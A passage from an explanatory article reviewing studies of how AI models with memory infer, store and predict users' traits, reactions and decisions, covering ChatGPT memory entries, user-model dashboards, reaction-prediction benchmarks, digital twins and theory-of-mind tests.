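GPT-4o also marked 52% of the entries as containing psychological information, meaning they described what the user wanted, intended, felt, believed, knew or perceived. One entry recorded a fear of failure over career decisions, and another recorded loneliness despite friends and family. Most were less intimate. Almost three quarters of the psychological entries fell under "desires", which includes ordinary preferences such as a taste for vegetarian recipes. Emotions appeared in 14% of them. ChatGPT evidently stored information that stays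 true for a while more often than passing moods, in line with OpenAI's stated aim. The researchers' own labels matched GPT-4o's 93% of the time here, so the 52% figure is more reliable than the 28%, though it covers a broad category.

### A guess stored as a fact

The study's headline accuracy figure is that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users said. This figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appeared somewhere in the user's history. The overlap was 47% for the message that triggered the entry and 63% for the whole conversation up to that point. Overlap rises with the amount of text compared, because a long history contains most common words. The history also included earlier memory entries written by ChatGPT, so an entry could match an older entry and still differ from anything the user typed.

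A second test is a better guide. GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the history, and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of ChatGPT's entries were rated too low. For example, one "unsupported" entry gave a user's name after a request for a cover letter, but the name may well have come from an uploaded file that GPT-4o had not seen. Two researchers checked 50 entries and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

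One of the weakly supported entries followed the request "Give me bands like Nirvana". ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." This is probably true, but the person might have been choosing music for a friend or wondering what else came out of Seattle in 1991. A wrong guess would have mattered little during the conversation, since the user would get a list of bands either way. Once saved, though, the guess looks exactly like something the user said, and it can influence suggestions about concerts or gifts long afterwards.

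The entry "User likes Nirvana" states a guess as a fact, without saying how likely it is to be true. The guess about the MPhil applicant came with a probability, which allowed for the possibility that the writer was an adviser instead. If ChatGPT saved ten guesses that each had an 80% chance of being right, two would be wrong on average, and nothing in the list would mark them. A later model reading the notes would have to treat all ten alike, and so would the user, unless they noticed an error.

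The donors were heavy ChatGPT users who lived mostly in the United States and Europe, were 73% men, and were willing to share their conversations with researchers. People with more to hide may have declined, which would mean the study understates how much sensitive material ChatGPT stores. The study also covers only the entries that the bio tool wrote. The 96% figure doesn't apply to the background process, which produces a running summary from whole chat histories without waiting for requests. The figures don't show how often a summary states a guess as fact.

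### Showing users the live estimate

An assistant may act on something it inferred about the user during the conversation that doesn't appear in its list of saved entries. Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, a dashboard beside the chat window, to show such inferences live. It displays the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status as estimated by linear probes in Llama 2 Chat, each with a confidence from 0 to 100%. All four begin as "unknown". The user can pin any of them, for instance by setting gender to "male", and the system then steers the model accordingly and generates a new answer.

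Nineteen people tried the dashboard. Each asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan, using an ordinary chatbot for one task, the dashboard without controls for another, and the full version for the third. They thought aloud, filled in questionnaires after using the ordinary and full versions, and gave a short interview at the end.

Eight participants expressed surprise that the model had a picture of them or that it was so accurate. The dashboard also explained some odd answers. One man who kept getting suggestions for dresses could now see that the model had classified him as a woman. When a participant planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives used the controls to move his socioeconomic status towards "low", the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. The researchers had not anticipated this kind of bias.

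Ten participants trusted the chatbot more when its picture of them was accurate, but what participants found when they used the controls often reduced their trust. Three people got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another participant, a woman who also got better answers that way, said "it felt like there was an extra filter over it". The chatbot's picture was also correct less often for women, in 59% of readings compared with 70% for men, though with only eleven women and eight men, the gap could be due to chance.

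Five participants said it was uncomfortable to watch the system infer their demographics, and seven worried about privacy. Wrong inferences could be hurtful, and one person pointed out that a poor user would have to mark themselves as poor to correct the display. Participants still rated their wish to see the user model at 6.1 on a seven-point scale and to use the controls at 6.0, and they were more willing to use the dashboard in future than the plain chatbot. Several preferred clicking a button to typing out their circumstances in every prompt. One said that if the model was always there, she would rather see and adjust it than have it hidden.

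It is hard to say how far this applies to other people. Sixteen of the 19 participants were students or researchers, 17 were under 35, all had at least a college degree, and most had a background in science or technology. People like this may enjoy testing a chatbot's stereotypes more than most. A single session with a researcher watching is also weak evidence of whether anyone would keep checking the display after a month. The sense of control that participants reported covered only four traits, so someone who corrected all four still couldn't see whether the model represented them as lonely, gullible or in a hurry.

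Only the companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could build such a display for them, because it requires access to the network's activity. The assistants' memory pages let users edit stored text, which is simpler and easier to understand, but they don't show what the assistant has inferred in the current conversation.

### Warning users before they send a message

Dash and colleagues propose Attribution Shield, a tool separate from the assistant that checks a message before the user sends it. It predicts the memory entry that ChatGPT might make from the message, warns the user if that entry would be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

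The researchers predicted the entries using three open models with between 20 and 32 billion parameters. They either trained each model on about 87 examples from five users or showed it ten examples in the prompt. Two of the researchers compared the predictions with the real entries and rated 78% from the trained models and 84% from the prompted ones as very similar. The researchers also estimated that if ChatGPT made an entry from every message, it would store many more entries, and about 32% to 35% of them would contain sensitive information, compared with 28% of the real ones.

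The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that the new version revealed less about the user for 94% of messages reworded by trained models and for all of those reworded by prompted models. ChatGPT's answers to the reworded messages were close to its answers to the originals, and the researchers judged them just as useful in 87% and 91% of cases.

None of this tested whether the new wording would stop ChatGPT from saving an entry. GPT-4o only compared two sentences and picked the more private one. The Nirvana entry gives reason to doubt that rewording would work, because "Give me bands like Nirvana" is already close to the impersonal style that the tool recommends. A request for strategies for quitting cannabis could just as easily produce "User wants to quit cannabis." The rewording does give the user deniability, since students and worried parents ask the same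 question, but that may help more when a person later reads the chat than when a system saves its best guess.

The tool can also make answers less useful, because some questions need personal details. Someone who describes their symptoms and blood sugar wants an answer about their own case, but a general question about diabetes would get a general reply. A sample of 36 messages is too small to measure this effect. The Shield also has to read everything the user types, so it protects privacy only if the user trusts whoever runs it.

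### Why deleting an entry does not stop the inference

Deleting a saved entry removes the record of an inference, but the assistant can still make the inference again. During pre-training, the network learned how students, novices or people with diabetes write. That knowledge remains in its weights, and the next conversation supplies new cues. In terms of the earlier odds calculation, a saved note that the user is an expert might start a conversation at odds of 30 to 1. Without the note, the odds might start at 1 to 1, but two telling phrases can bring them back to 30 to 1.

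In the dashboard study, Llama 2 Chat had no stored profile of the participants, yet after six turns about outfits or travel, most of the dashboard's readings for age, gender and education were right. If a user deleted "User is a woman in her twenties" from a memory page, the assistant would probably make the same guess again before the end of the next conversation, whether or not the product saved it.

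An assistant with memory can also recreate a deleted entry from old chats. The open models that predicted ChatGPT's entries needed little more than the user's messages, so deleting an entry but keeping the chat leaves most of what a system needs to write it again. OpenAI advises users to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any other copies. It also warns that if someone turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats that remain in the history. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app to start by deleting every chat that contains it.

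Sensitive subjects left out of memory can also be inferred from other information. With Claude's default settings, a gluten allergy should stay out of the notes. But if the user plans gluten-free dinners every week, an entry about favourite recipes or a search through past chats could still suggest the allergy.

Correcting a wrong guess in memory may work better than deleting it. Deletion leaves the model with no stored evidence to counter the next misleading cue, while a note such as "User does not like Nirvana; the request was for a friend" provides that evidence in the next conversation. A correction may still fail. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that stereotyped hobbies could shift a model's internal representation of a user away from an identity the user had stated outright. Temporary chats in ChatGPT and incognito chats in Claude keep the inference out of memory, but the assistant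 can still make it and act on it during the chat.

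## How well assistants predict a user's reactions

Suppose an assistant gives the MPhil applicant the deadline and adds three paragraphs on how to write a research proposal. A researcher could test how well the assistant predicts this user by asking it to guess the user's next message (perhaps a question about fees) or unspoken reaction (perhaps annoyance at the extra paragraphs). The researcher could also ask it to guess a later decision, such as whether the user applies, or the user's answer to a new question, such as whether universities should charge foreign students more.

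Researchers need different evidence to check each of these four kinds of prediction. The user's next message is in the conversation log, but only the user can report an unspoken reaction. Researchers have to record what people did after the conversation to check predicted decisions, and survey the same people again to check predicted answers to new questions.

Each target also needs a baseline, the score a predictor would get knowing nothing about the particular user. If 75% of users are satisfied with an answer, a program that always predicts "satisfied" is right 75% of the time.

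### Unspoken reactions

The best evidence on unspoken reactions comes from *ThoughtTrace*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, MIT and Google. They recruited 1,058 people through Prolific and gave each of them two ten-minute tasks of their own choosing. Each person used one of 20 models without knowing which. Participants could attach a note to any message they sent, giving their reason for sending it, and to any answer, giving their reaction. The assistant never saw the notes. The researchers collected 2,155 conversations with 17,058 messages and 10,174 notes.

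They then asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to guess what the users had written. To guess a reason, a model read the conversation up to and including the user's message. To guess a reaction, it read the conversation up to the assistant's answer, plus the user's next message if there was one. It had to reply with a single sentence in the user's voice. A different model compared this sentence with the user's note and scored it from 1 to 5. A 2 meant a vague or incidental connection, a 3 meant the guess captured some of the note but not its core, and a 5 meant a full match.

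| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for a message (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 3.02 | 2.94 | 2.93 |
| Reaction to an answer (1 to 5) | 2.36 | 2.87 | 2.40 | 2.54 |
| Next message, from the conversation alone (0 to 100) | 21.4 | 22.1 | 21.3 | 21.6 |
| Next message, with the user's notes added (0 to 100) | 27.4 | 28.9 | 35.5 | 30.6 |

On average, the assistants' guesses about users' reactions scored between a vague connection and a partial match. GPT-5.4 scored lower than Gemini and Claude, but this doesn't show that it is the weakest predictor. Gemini or Claude judged its guesses, while GPT-5.4 judged theirs, so a stricter judge could account for the difference.

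The task was also easier than prediction, because the models could often see the user's reply, which an assistant doesn't have when deciding what to say. The reply helped less than one might expect, because people rarely say what they think of an answer. GPT-5.4 rated how much of a user's reaction the next message expressed, also from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.00. The average was higher, at 3.22, for how much a message expressed the user's reasons for sending it.

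Sometimes a user's next message was a misleading sign of how they felt about the answer. One user asked for a quick meal before going to the gym, got a recipe with a breakdown of protein and carbohydrates, and replied that they had no microwave. GPT-5.4 inferred that the user was partly disappointed, but in their note the user praised the detail. Another user asked for a three-day workout plan and got one with unrequested advice on nutrition and cardio. The user then asked for a five-day diet, and Gemini inferred from this that they were satisfied, but in their note they complained that they had only wanted the workout plan.

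A human reader might easily make the same mistakes. In story-based tests of mental-state reasoning, the writer decides what a character thinks, but here several reactions fit the same conversation and only the user knows which is right. The published scores do not include human guesses, so readers cannot tell from them how far the models fall short of an attentive person.

They don't include a generic guess either. According to the researchers' labels, 72% of the reactions were plain approval, 3% were approval with a small request, and 24% were complaints about an answer's content, style or length. A program that always wrote "I'm happy with this answer" would be right about whether the user approved most of the time, but would lose marks for missing what the user liked. Without a score for that program, it is hard to tell how much of the 2.54 comes from understanding the individual user.

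The notes show that an assistant misses much of users' dissatisfaction if it looks only at what they type in the conversation. In 1,985 of the conversations, the researchers found 1,000 usable cases of dissatisfaction in the notes, but only 450 in users' follow-up messages. The exact ratio depends on the labelling, since they classified notes and messages with different instructions.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite the disappointing answers, then trained a small Qwen model to prefer the rewrites. On Arena-Hard, a test of how well models follow instructions, the Qwen model's style-adjusted win rate rose from 22.5% to 48.1% with rewrites based on the notes and to 43.6% with rewrites based on messages. The notes supplied more than twice as many training examples, which may explain some of the advantage.

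Writing notes may have changed the reactions, because people who know they will have to describe a reaction may form a clearer opinion. People can also report only what they notice. The researchers therefore describe the notes as reported thoughts, which may differ from what people thought at the time.

### The next message

*ThoughtTrace* also tested how well the three models could predict each user's next message. A judge scored the predictions from 0 to 100, where 25 meant a vague or incidental overlap with the real message and 50 meant a partial match that missed the core. The models averaged 21.6 when given only the conversation and 30.6 when also given the user's notes.

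This is the source of the study's headline gain of 41.7%:

(30.6 − 21.6) / 21.6 = 0.417.

The models improved by nine points on a 100-point scale, from just below the score for a vague overlap to just above it. The 41.7% figure does not mean that they predicted 41.7% of messages.

Some users expressed unhappiness in their notes that did not show in the conversation. One person asked what to do in Paris and received a five-day itinerary of about 1,500 words that ended with questions about dates and budget. The user noted that the answer was overwhelming, then asked for just the top three activities. Without the note, GPT-5.4 and Gemini predicted that the user would supply details such as dates and budget, and Claude predicted a question about when to visit. With the note, all three predicted a request for a shorter list.

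An assistant would not normally have these notes. It could try to infer them, but the models' guesses about reactions were poor, and guesses based on the same conversation add no new information about the user. At best, they would help the model better use the information it already has. The test also included only notes that a model had rated at least 4 out of 5 for informativeness, so ordinary notes would probably help less.

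Some notes were also similar to the user's next message. A user who had written "It always ask me questions" then asked the assistant why it always asked questions. Other notes were misleading. Someone learning the piano complained in a note about too many bullet points, but their next message was about classical music and jazz. All three models made worse predictions with that note than without it. To predict a message, a model has to predict what the user thinks and which of those thoughts they will type.

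All of these predictions were made on request. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tested whether models write plausible user messages without being told to predict anything. Eleven open models answered questions in maths, science and instruction following, then continued writing in the user's place. Another model judged whether each continuation was a genuine follow-up, meaning one that reacted to something in the conversation.

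When the models always chose the most probable next token, genuine follow-ups were rare. The eight Qwen3.5 models solved between 42% and 97% of a set of school maths problems, and the largest did best. After these problems, five of them never wrote a genuine follow-up, and the other three did at most 1% of the time. Across all the tests, the Qwen models usually repeated the original question. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models usually repeated the assistant's answer.

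Follow-ups became more common when the researchers allowed less probable tokens to be sampled. For the Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the rate on the maths problems rose from zero to 22%. Cutting off the end of an answer also raised the rate for some models. GLM-4.7, another open model, went from about 1% to 55% on the maths problems, often because it generated a request for the missing part. These models could evidently produce a user's reply, but it was rarely their most probable continuation.

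The test measured whether a message was plausible, not whether it matched what a real user wrote. It also relied heavily on questions that people may have no reason to follow up, such as a maths problem the assistant has answered correctly. The two-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote genuine follow-ups for 1% to 2% of the science and instruction-following questions, but for 37% of a set of health conversations. The near-zero rates are therefore not a reliable measure of how well models predict users in ordinary conversation.

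They do show that a model can get much better at answering without getting better at continuing as the user. This fits how developers train assistants, since pre-training rewards predicting all kinds of writers, but later training concentrates on the assistant's side of the conversation. When Shekkizhar and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter model for collaboration over several turns, its follow-up rate on health conversations rose to between 47% and 54%, depending on the training method. Neither method trained it directly on user messages. The method that raised the follow-up rate more cut the model's maths accuracy from 63% to 40%, while the other slightly improved it.

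### The criteria a user will apply

An assistant that can predict what a user wants from an answer may not need to predict their exact words. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) uses follow-up messages in WildChat to infer what users wanted. For example, if someone asks for a travel plan and then requests hotels within a budget, the follow-up suggests that they had expected affordable hotels. It collects 34,876 such expectations from 12,000 conversations, an average of 2.91 each.

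They then showed six models only the user's first message and asked them to list the criteria that the user would apply. For one conversation, a model's coverage is

coverage = expectations matched by the model's list / all expectations found in the follow-ups.

If the follow-ups contain three expectations and the model's list of guesses includes one of them, coverage is 1/3. Even with ten guesses per message, the best model's average coverage was only about 40%. That is about 1.2 out of 2.91 expectations, so ten guesses typically identified little more than one thing the user went on to ask for. The models were better at anticipating wishes about organisation and presentation than about practical usefulness or keeping to the user's constraints.

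Current assistants would probably do better in practice. The test used GPT-4o and five small open models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, which are far less capable than today's leading models. The expectations also came from users' follow-ups, so they mostly describe what the original assistant had failed to provide. If the first answer already met an expectation, the user had no reason to mention it and the test left it out, so the remaining expectations are likely to be the hard ones.

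Users may also form expectations only after reading an answer. Someone may not realise they want hotels near the station until they see a plan with an early train. If the model fails to predict this from the first message, that is weak evidence that it misunderstood the message.

A program that always guessed "make it practical" and "follow my instructions" would be a useful baseline. Many of the expectations concerned practicality or following instructions, so it might match some of them without reading the message. The published comparison covers only the six models, so it does not show how much of the 40% depends on the particular user.

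Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that assistants disappoint users mainly because they fail to infer what users want. Models' answers tended to miss the same kinds of expectations that the models failed to predict, which supports this view. However, the researchers' method for telling a small Llama model what the user likely expected raised its satisfaction score only from 2.17 to 2.37 out of 5. Either the method conveyed the expectations poorly, or the model could not meet them even when it had a better idea of them.

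### A later decision

Anyone who hopes to influence users will care most about their later decisions, but researchers cannot see most of these. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which each decision comes right after a conversation. Forty-two people at a Chinese university played six rounds against each of five AI agents, 1,260 rounds in total. All five agents were GPT-4o, each instructed to show a different personality trait strongly, such as agreeableness or extraversion.

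In each round, the player and the agent could talk before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they got two points each. If only one defected, the defector got three and the other got nothing. If both defected, neither got anything. So a player could gain by promising to cooperate and then defecting, if the agent believed the promise.

Eight open models that had not played later predicted the players' decisions from the rules and different combinations of earlier decisions and conversations. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen round in which the player cooperated gets a higher score than one in which the player defected. Random guessing gives 0.5. Earlier decisions alone gave 0.80 and conversations alone gave 0.70. Both together gave 0.79, so adding the conversations to the earlier decisions made no detectable improvement.

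Players' announcements of what they would do were poor evidence because 96% of them were promises to cooperate. The researchers labelled 646 announcements in the second to fifth games and compared the models' accuracy with and without the conversation from the same round.

| | Rounds | Without the conversation | With the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player kept their word | 470 | 76% | 95% |
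| Player broke their word | 176 | 65% | 17% |
| All announcements | 646 | 73% | 74% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the models became more accurate on honest players and less accurate on dishonest ones, by about the same amount. Assuming that every announcement was true would have given the right prediction in 470 of the 646 rounds, or 73%. With access to the conversation, the models did almost no better than this.

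Announcements of a new choice were informative, but the models gave them too much weight. In 53 rounds, players announced a choice they had not yet made in that game, such as cooperating after having always defected. They kept their word 40% of the time. Based on earlier decisions alone, the models gave the announced choice a probability of only 13%, but after reading the round's conversation they raised it to 69%.

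Much of this error disappeared when the models were given a record that paired each player's earlier announcements with what the player then did. In the same 53 rounds, the average prediction fell from 69% to 40%, which matched the players' behaviour. Supplying the earlier conversations without linking them to the outcomes lowered it only to 60%. With only 53 rounds from 20 people, the exact match is partly luck, but the difference between the two formats suggests that models use a person's record better when it explicitly links what the person said to what they did.

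The models also largely missed how much cooperation depended on the agent. In the second to fifth games, players cooperated with the agreeable agent in 70.6% of rounds and with the extraverted one in 54.5%. Given all the decisions and conversations, the models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%. The predictions were too low for the agreeable agent and too high for the extraverted one. Across all five agents, the errors cancelled out almost exactly, so the average alone would have made the predictions look unbiased.

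Personality may not fully explain the players' behaviour, because the instructions also changed how often the agents cooperated. Even so, the models' predictions barely changed, although the models had seen the agents' decisions and messages. The players were students with little at stake, and Zhang and colleagues tested fairly small models with extended reasoning turned off. More capable models might take better account of the agent. The finding is a reason to doubt that assistants can predict a user's reactions from a fixed profile alone, since people may respond differently to the same request from an assistant with a different manner.

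### Answers to new questions

A digital twin is a language model that receives one real person's data and answers as that person would. Twins provide the most direct test of how much knowing the individual helps, because researchers can remove the personal data and see how much worse the predictions become.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built AI twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews that covered topics from their life stories to their views on social issues. According to *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the researchers put each person's full transcript in the model's prompt and told it to imitate them. They then compared the twins' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and backgrounds, with the participants' own.

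People do not always give the same answer twice, so the participants repeated the survey two weeks later. The researchers divided the twins' accuracy by the participants' own consistency to get a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the twin matches / share of answers the person repeats.

If a person repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 68%, the normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean the twin gets 85% of the answers right.

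The first version of the paper reported 0.85 for twins built from interviews. A later version reports 0.83 for interviews, 0.82 for survey answers and 0.86 for both combined. Twins built only from demographics reached 0.74. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reports that a short paragraph in the participant's own words was also less useful than an interview.

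Normalised accuracy corrects for people's inconsistency but not for lucky guesses. The later version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), lists results for individual questions. When asked whether the United States spends too little, too much or about the right amount on space exploration, twins matched 33% of people's answers, the same as choosing at random among the three options. Their normalised accuracy was still 0.45, because people often changed their own answers. The twins did much better on a question about people's family circumstances at 16, with a normalised accuracy of 0.97. The two-hour interview covered each person's life story, so it may well have contained the answer.

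A person's consistency is not a strict upper limit on a twin's accuracy either. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of their answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A twin that always answers "yes" matches them 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.80 / 0.68 ≈ 1.18. The ratio exceeds 1 because the twin leaves out the person's fluctuations, not because it models them better than they understand themselves.

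A second project, Twin-2K-500, built digital twins of more than 2,000 people from over 500 survey answers each. The twins predicted answers to held-back questions with 72% accuracy, or 88% relative to the participants' own consistency. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared the same twins with predictions from demographics alone, which the original project had not done. The researchers invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job.

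The researchers scored each answer by dividing the gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by 1/6, so it scores 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between twins and people for each question, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

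| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers from the person | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using more than 500 answers improved accuracy by 0.014 over using no personal information, but by only 0.002 over using demographics, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full twins correlated more strongly with people's answers, but the correlation was still weak at 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people on a single question (0.197² ≈ 0.04).

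The model does not seem to be the main problem. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for these results and also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models. The best correlation across all these versions was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 when it was made to choose its most probable answers.

### How both results can be true

Twins can be about 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers and still add little to a generic prediction, because the two statements use different comparisons. Much of what people say in a survey is common to most people or to people like them. In the results from Park, Zou and colleagues, demographics alone already gave 0.74. The interview closed about a third of the distance from there to the person's own consistency:

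(0.83 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.35.

With interviews and surveys combined, the figure is 0.46. That is a substantial gain from personal data, but much smaller than a score of 0.86 alone suggests.

The Twin-2K-500 results show the same thing. The twins' accuracy was 0.72 on the original questions and 0.748 in the new studies. The first result looked impressive and the second disappointing, largely because Peng and colleagues added generic predictions for comparison in the new studies.

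The two groups also calculated correlation differently. Park, Zou and colleagues calculated it across questions for each person, which measures whether the twin gives high answers to the same questions as the person. Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question, which measures whether the people who give higher answers have twins that do too. Suppose Ann rates her agreement with three statements as 7, 2 and 4, and Ben rates his as 6, 1 and 5. A model that gives 6, 2 and 4 for everyone has a high correlation with both of them across the statements, because its answers reflect which statements are popular. But its answers for Ann and Ben are identical, so they don't show who agrees more with any statement.

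Predictions can also be equally accurate but differ in how well they correlate with people's actual answers. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, so both kinds of twin are equally accurate, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control. An assistant might likewise work out which of two users is more likely to want a short answer but misjudge how short it should be for both.

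These differences do not fully explain the disagreement. Personal data added between 0.08 and 0.12 to normalised accuracy in one study and almost nothing to accuracy in the other. The format of the data is unlikely to be the main reason, since Park, Zou and colleagues got nearly the same result from surveys as from interviews. A more likely reason is that their questions were closer to what the model had been told. Knowing how someone feels about welfare helps a model predict their views on government spending, but is much less help in predicting whether they would accept an algorithm in hiring. Peng and colleagues also point out that well-known surveys and experiments may be in a model's training data. No study has yet given both kinds of twins the same new questions, so this explanation remains untested.

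In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5's predictions of how groups would answer new survey questions had an average error of 0.033, meaning that about 3% of people would have to change their answer for the predicted and real distributions to match. But even a perfect prediction about a group can be a poor guide to individuals. If a model's only information is that exactly 60% of people support a policy, its best guess about any one person will be right only 60% of the time.

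Twins also stay too close to the model's default answer. In the study by Peng and colleagues, twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the answers of full twins were closer to those of a model with no personal data (a gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). They were closest to those of the demographic twins (0.132). Although the model received hundreds of facts about each person, it evidently still relied mainly on the answer it would give for anyone, or for anyone of the same age, education and politics.

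The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits. They also gave correct answers that the real participants did not know, and made some common errors of judgement less often. An assistant with the same tendencies would be most likely to misjudge users with less education or more unusual opinions, and might overestimate how much they already know.

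## Whether predicting people amounts to understanding them

Users who feel that an assistant understands them usually mean that it grasps what they believe, want and feel, and how this leads them to act, not just that it predicts them well. This ability is called theory of mind. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the phrase in 1978, in an article on whether chimpanzees have this ability.

The best-known test is a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back for her marble, where will she look first? The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble and still believes it is there. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble actually is. Children begin to get such questions right at about age four.

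The story uses a false belief so that anyone who answers from the facts gets it wrong. But *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simple rule also gives the right answer, namely that people look for things where they last saw them. A child or a language model could follow that rule without any notion of belief.

### Stating, applying and changing a belief

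Explicit theory of mind is the ability to state what someone believes, for example that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. Applied theory of mind means using knowledge of that belief to predict or choose an action, as when someone predicts that Sally will open the basket. Planning theory of mind means acting to change what someone believes so that they behave differently. For example, Anne could leave the box open so that Sally sees the marble.

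An assistant might need all three. Suppose the MPhil applicant thinks the deadline is in May when it is in March. The assistant could state the mistake correctly but fail to foresee that the applicant will put off asking for references. Or it could foresee the delay but put the March date in the fourth paragraph, where the applicant misses it.

### Associations and causes

A system can predict behaviour from cues alone. For example, a system that has read enough stories may have learned that characters return to the last place they saw an object. Moore and colleagues call this associative theory of mind. In causal theory of mind, the system assumes that what people see and hear determines what they believe, and that their beliefs and wishes together determine what they do.

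Both approaches give the same answer for the original story, but they can differ when the story changes. Suppose a friend phones Sally and tells her the marble is in the box. The rule that she will look where she last saw the marble still predicts the basket. On a causal model, the call changes her belief if she trusts the friend, so she will go to the box. If she also wants Anne to think the trick has worked, she may open the basket anyway.

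An associative system could also learn a rule for phone calls, but the number of rules grows quickly. If there are five ways for Sally to learn where the marble is and four things she might do about it, linking every cue to every action takes 20 links. Linking each cue to a belief about where the marble is, and that belief to each action, takes nine. A system with a causal model like this can therefore handle new combinations of cues and actions. Testing a system on familiar stories cannot show whether it has such a model.

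### How models have done on the stories

In early tests, large language models could correctly answer questions about classic false-belief stories. In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3 failed when he altered the stories in ways that seem trivial to people. This suggested that the model had learned the usual pattern of such stories but not the principle behind it.

Newer models handle altered stories much better, particularly models trained to reason at length before answering. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and a Claude model with its reasoning switched on and off in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. All of them solved the original type of story. Only Grok made a mistake on a harder type, about what one character thinks another believes.

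The researchers also wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because the published ones may have been in the training data. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and later reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. Across the 14 stories, it earned 50% of the points without reasoning and 71% with it.

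Every model failed one kind of alteration. In one example, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Adu could see on his return that the flower was gone, but Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because the change is only obvious to someone who pictures the scene. Matching the story to a familiar type would also produce this answer. The researchers attribute the general improvement to models finding the right answer more reliably, and doubt that it reflects a new kind of reasoning about minds.

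### Predicting "rock" and playing scissors

A rock-paper-scissors player can correctly predict "rock" and still lose by choosing scissors. SimpleToM, a set of short stories by Gu and colleagues, tests models for a similar failure. A story might describe a shopper carrying a sealed carton of sour milk to the till. The model has to say whether the shopper knows the milk is sour, what the shopper will do next, and whether that behaviour was reasonable. The stories avoid words like "thinks" and "sees", which could give the answer away.

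In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three open models on SimpleToM. Llama 3.1 8B was right about what the characters knew 99.4% of the time, but right about what they would do only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. To score so far below that, the model must have favoured the wrong answer, probably by predicting what someone who knew the fact the character was missing would do.

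The researchers considered two explanations. The model might lack the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action, or it might have the relevant knowledge but not use it unless the prompt calls for it. Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Adding a brief round of training on a related question and its answer, just before each test question, raised it to 69.7%. Much of the failure on these stories therefore came from not using information that the model could already state.

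That explanation is incomplete. Showing Llama a related question and its answer raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 66.0%, but lowered its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. On a different test, about how mental states change over time, the best of the three models got only 42.2% right even when the researchers gave it a table of the characters' mental states. All three models have 20 billion parameters or fewer, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in the most capable models.

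Games test more directly whether a model acts on its predictions. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while a computer-run employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer adapted to the player's choices during the game. In one version, the model first predicted the employer's choice and its own move followed from that prediction, so it could not predict one choice and act as if it expected the other.

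| Model | Average payoff, choosing directly | Average payoff, predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
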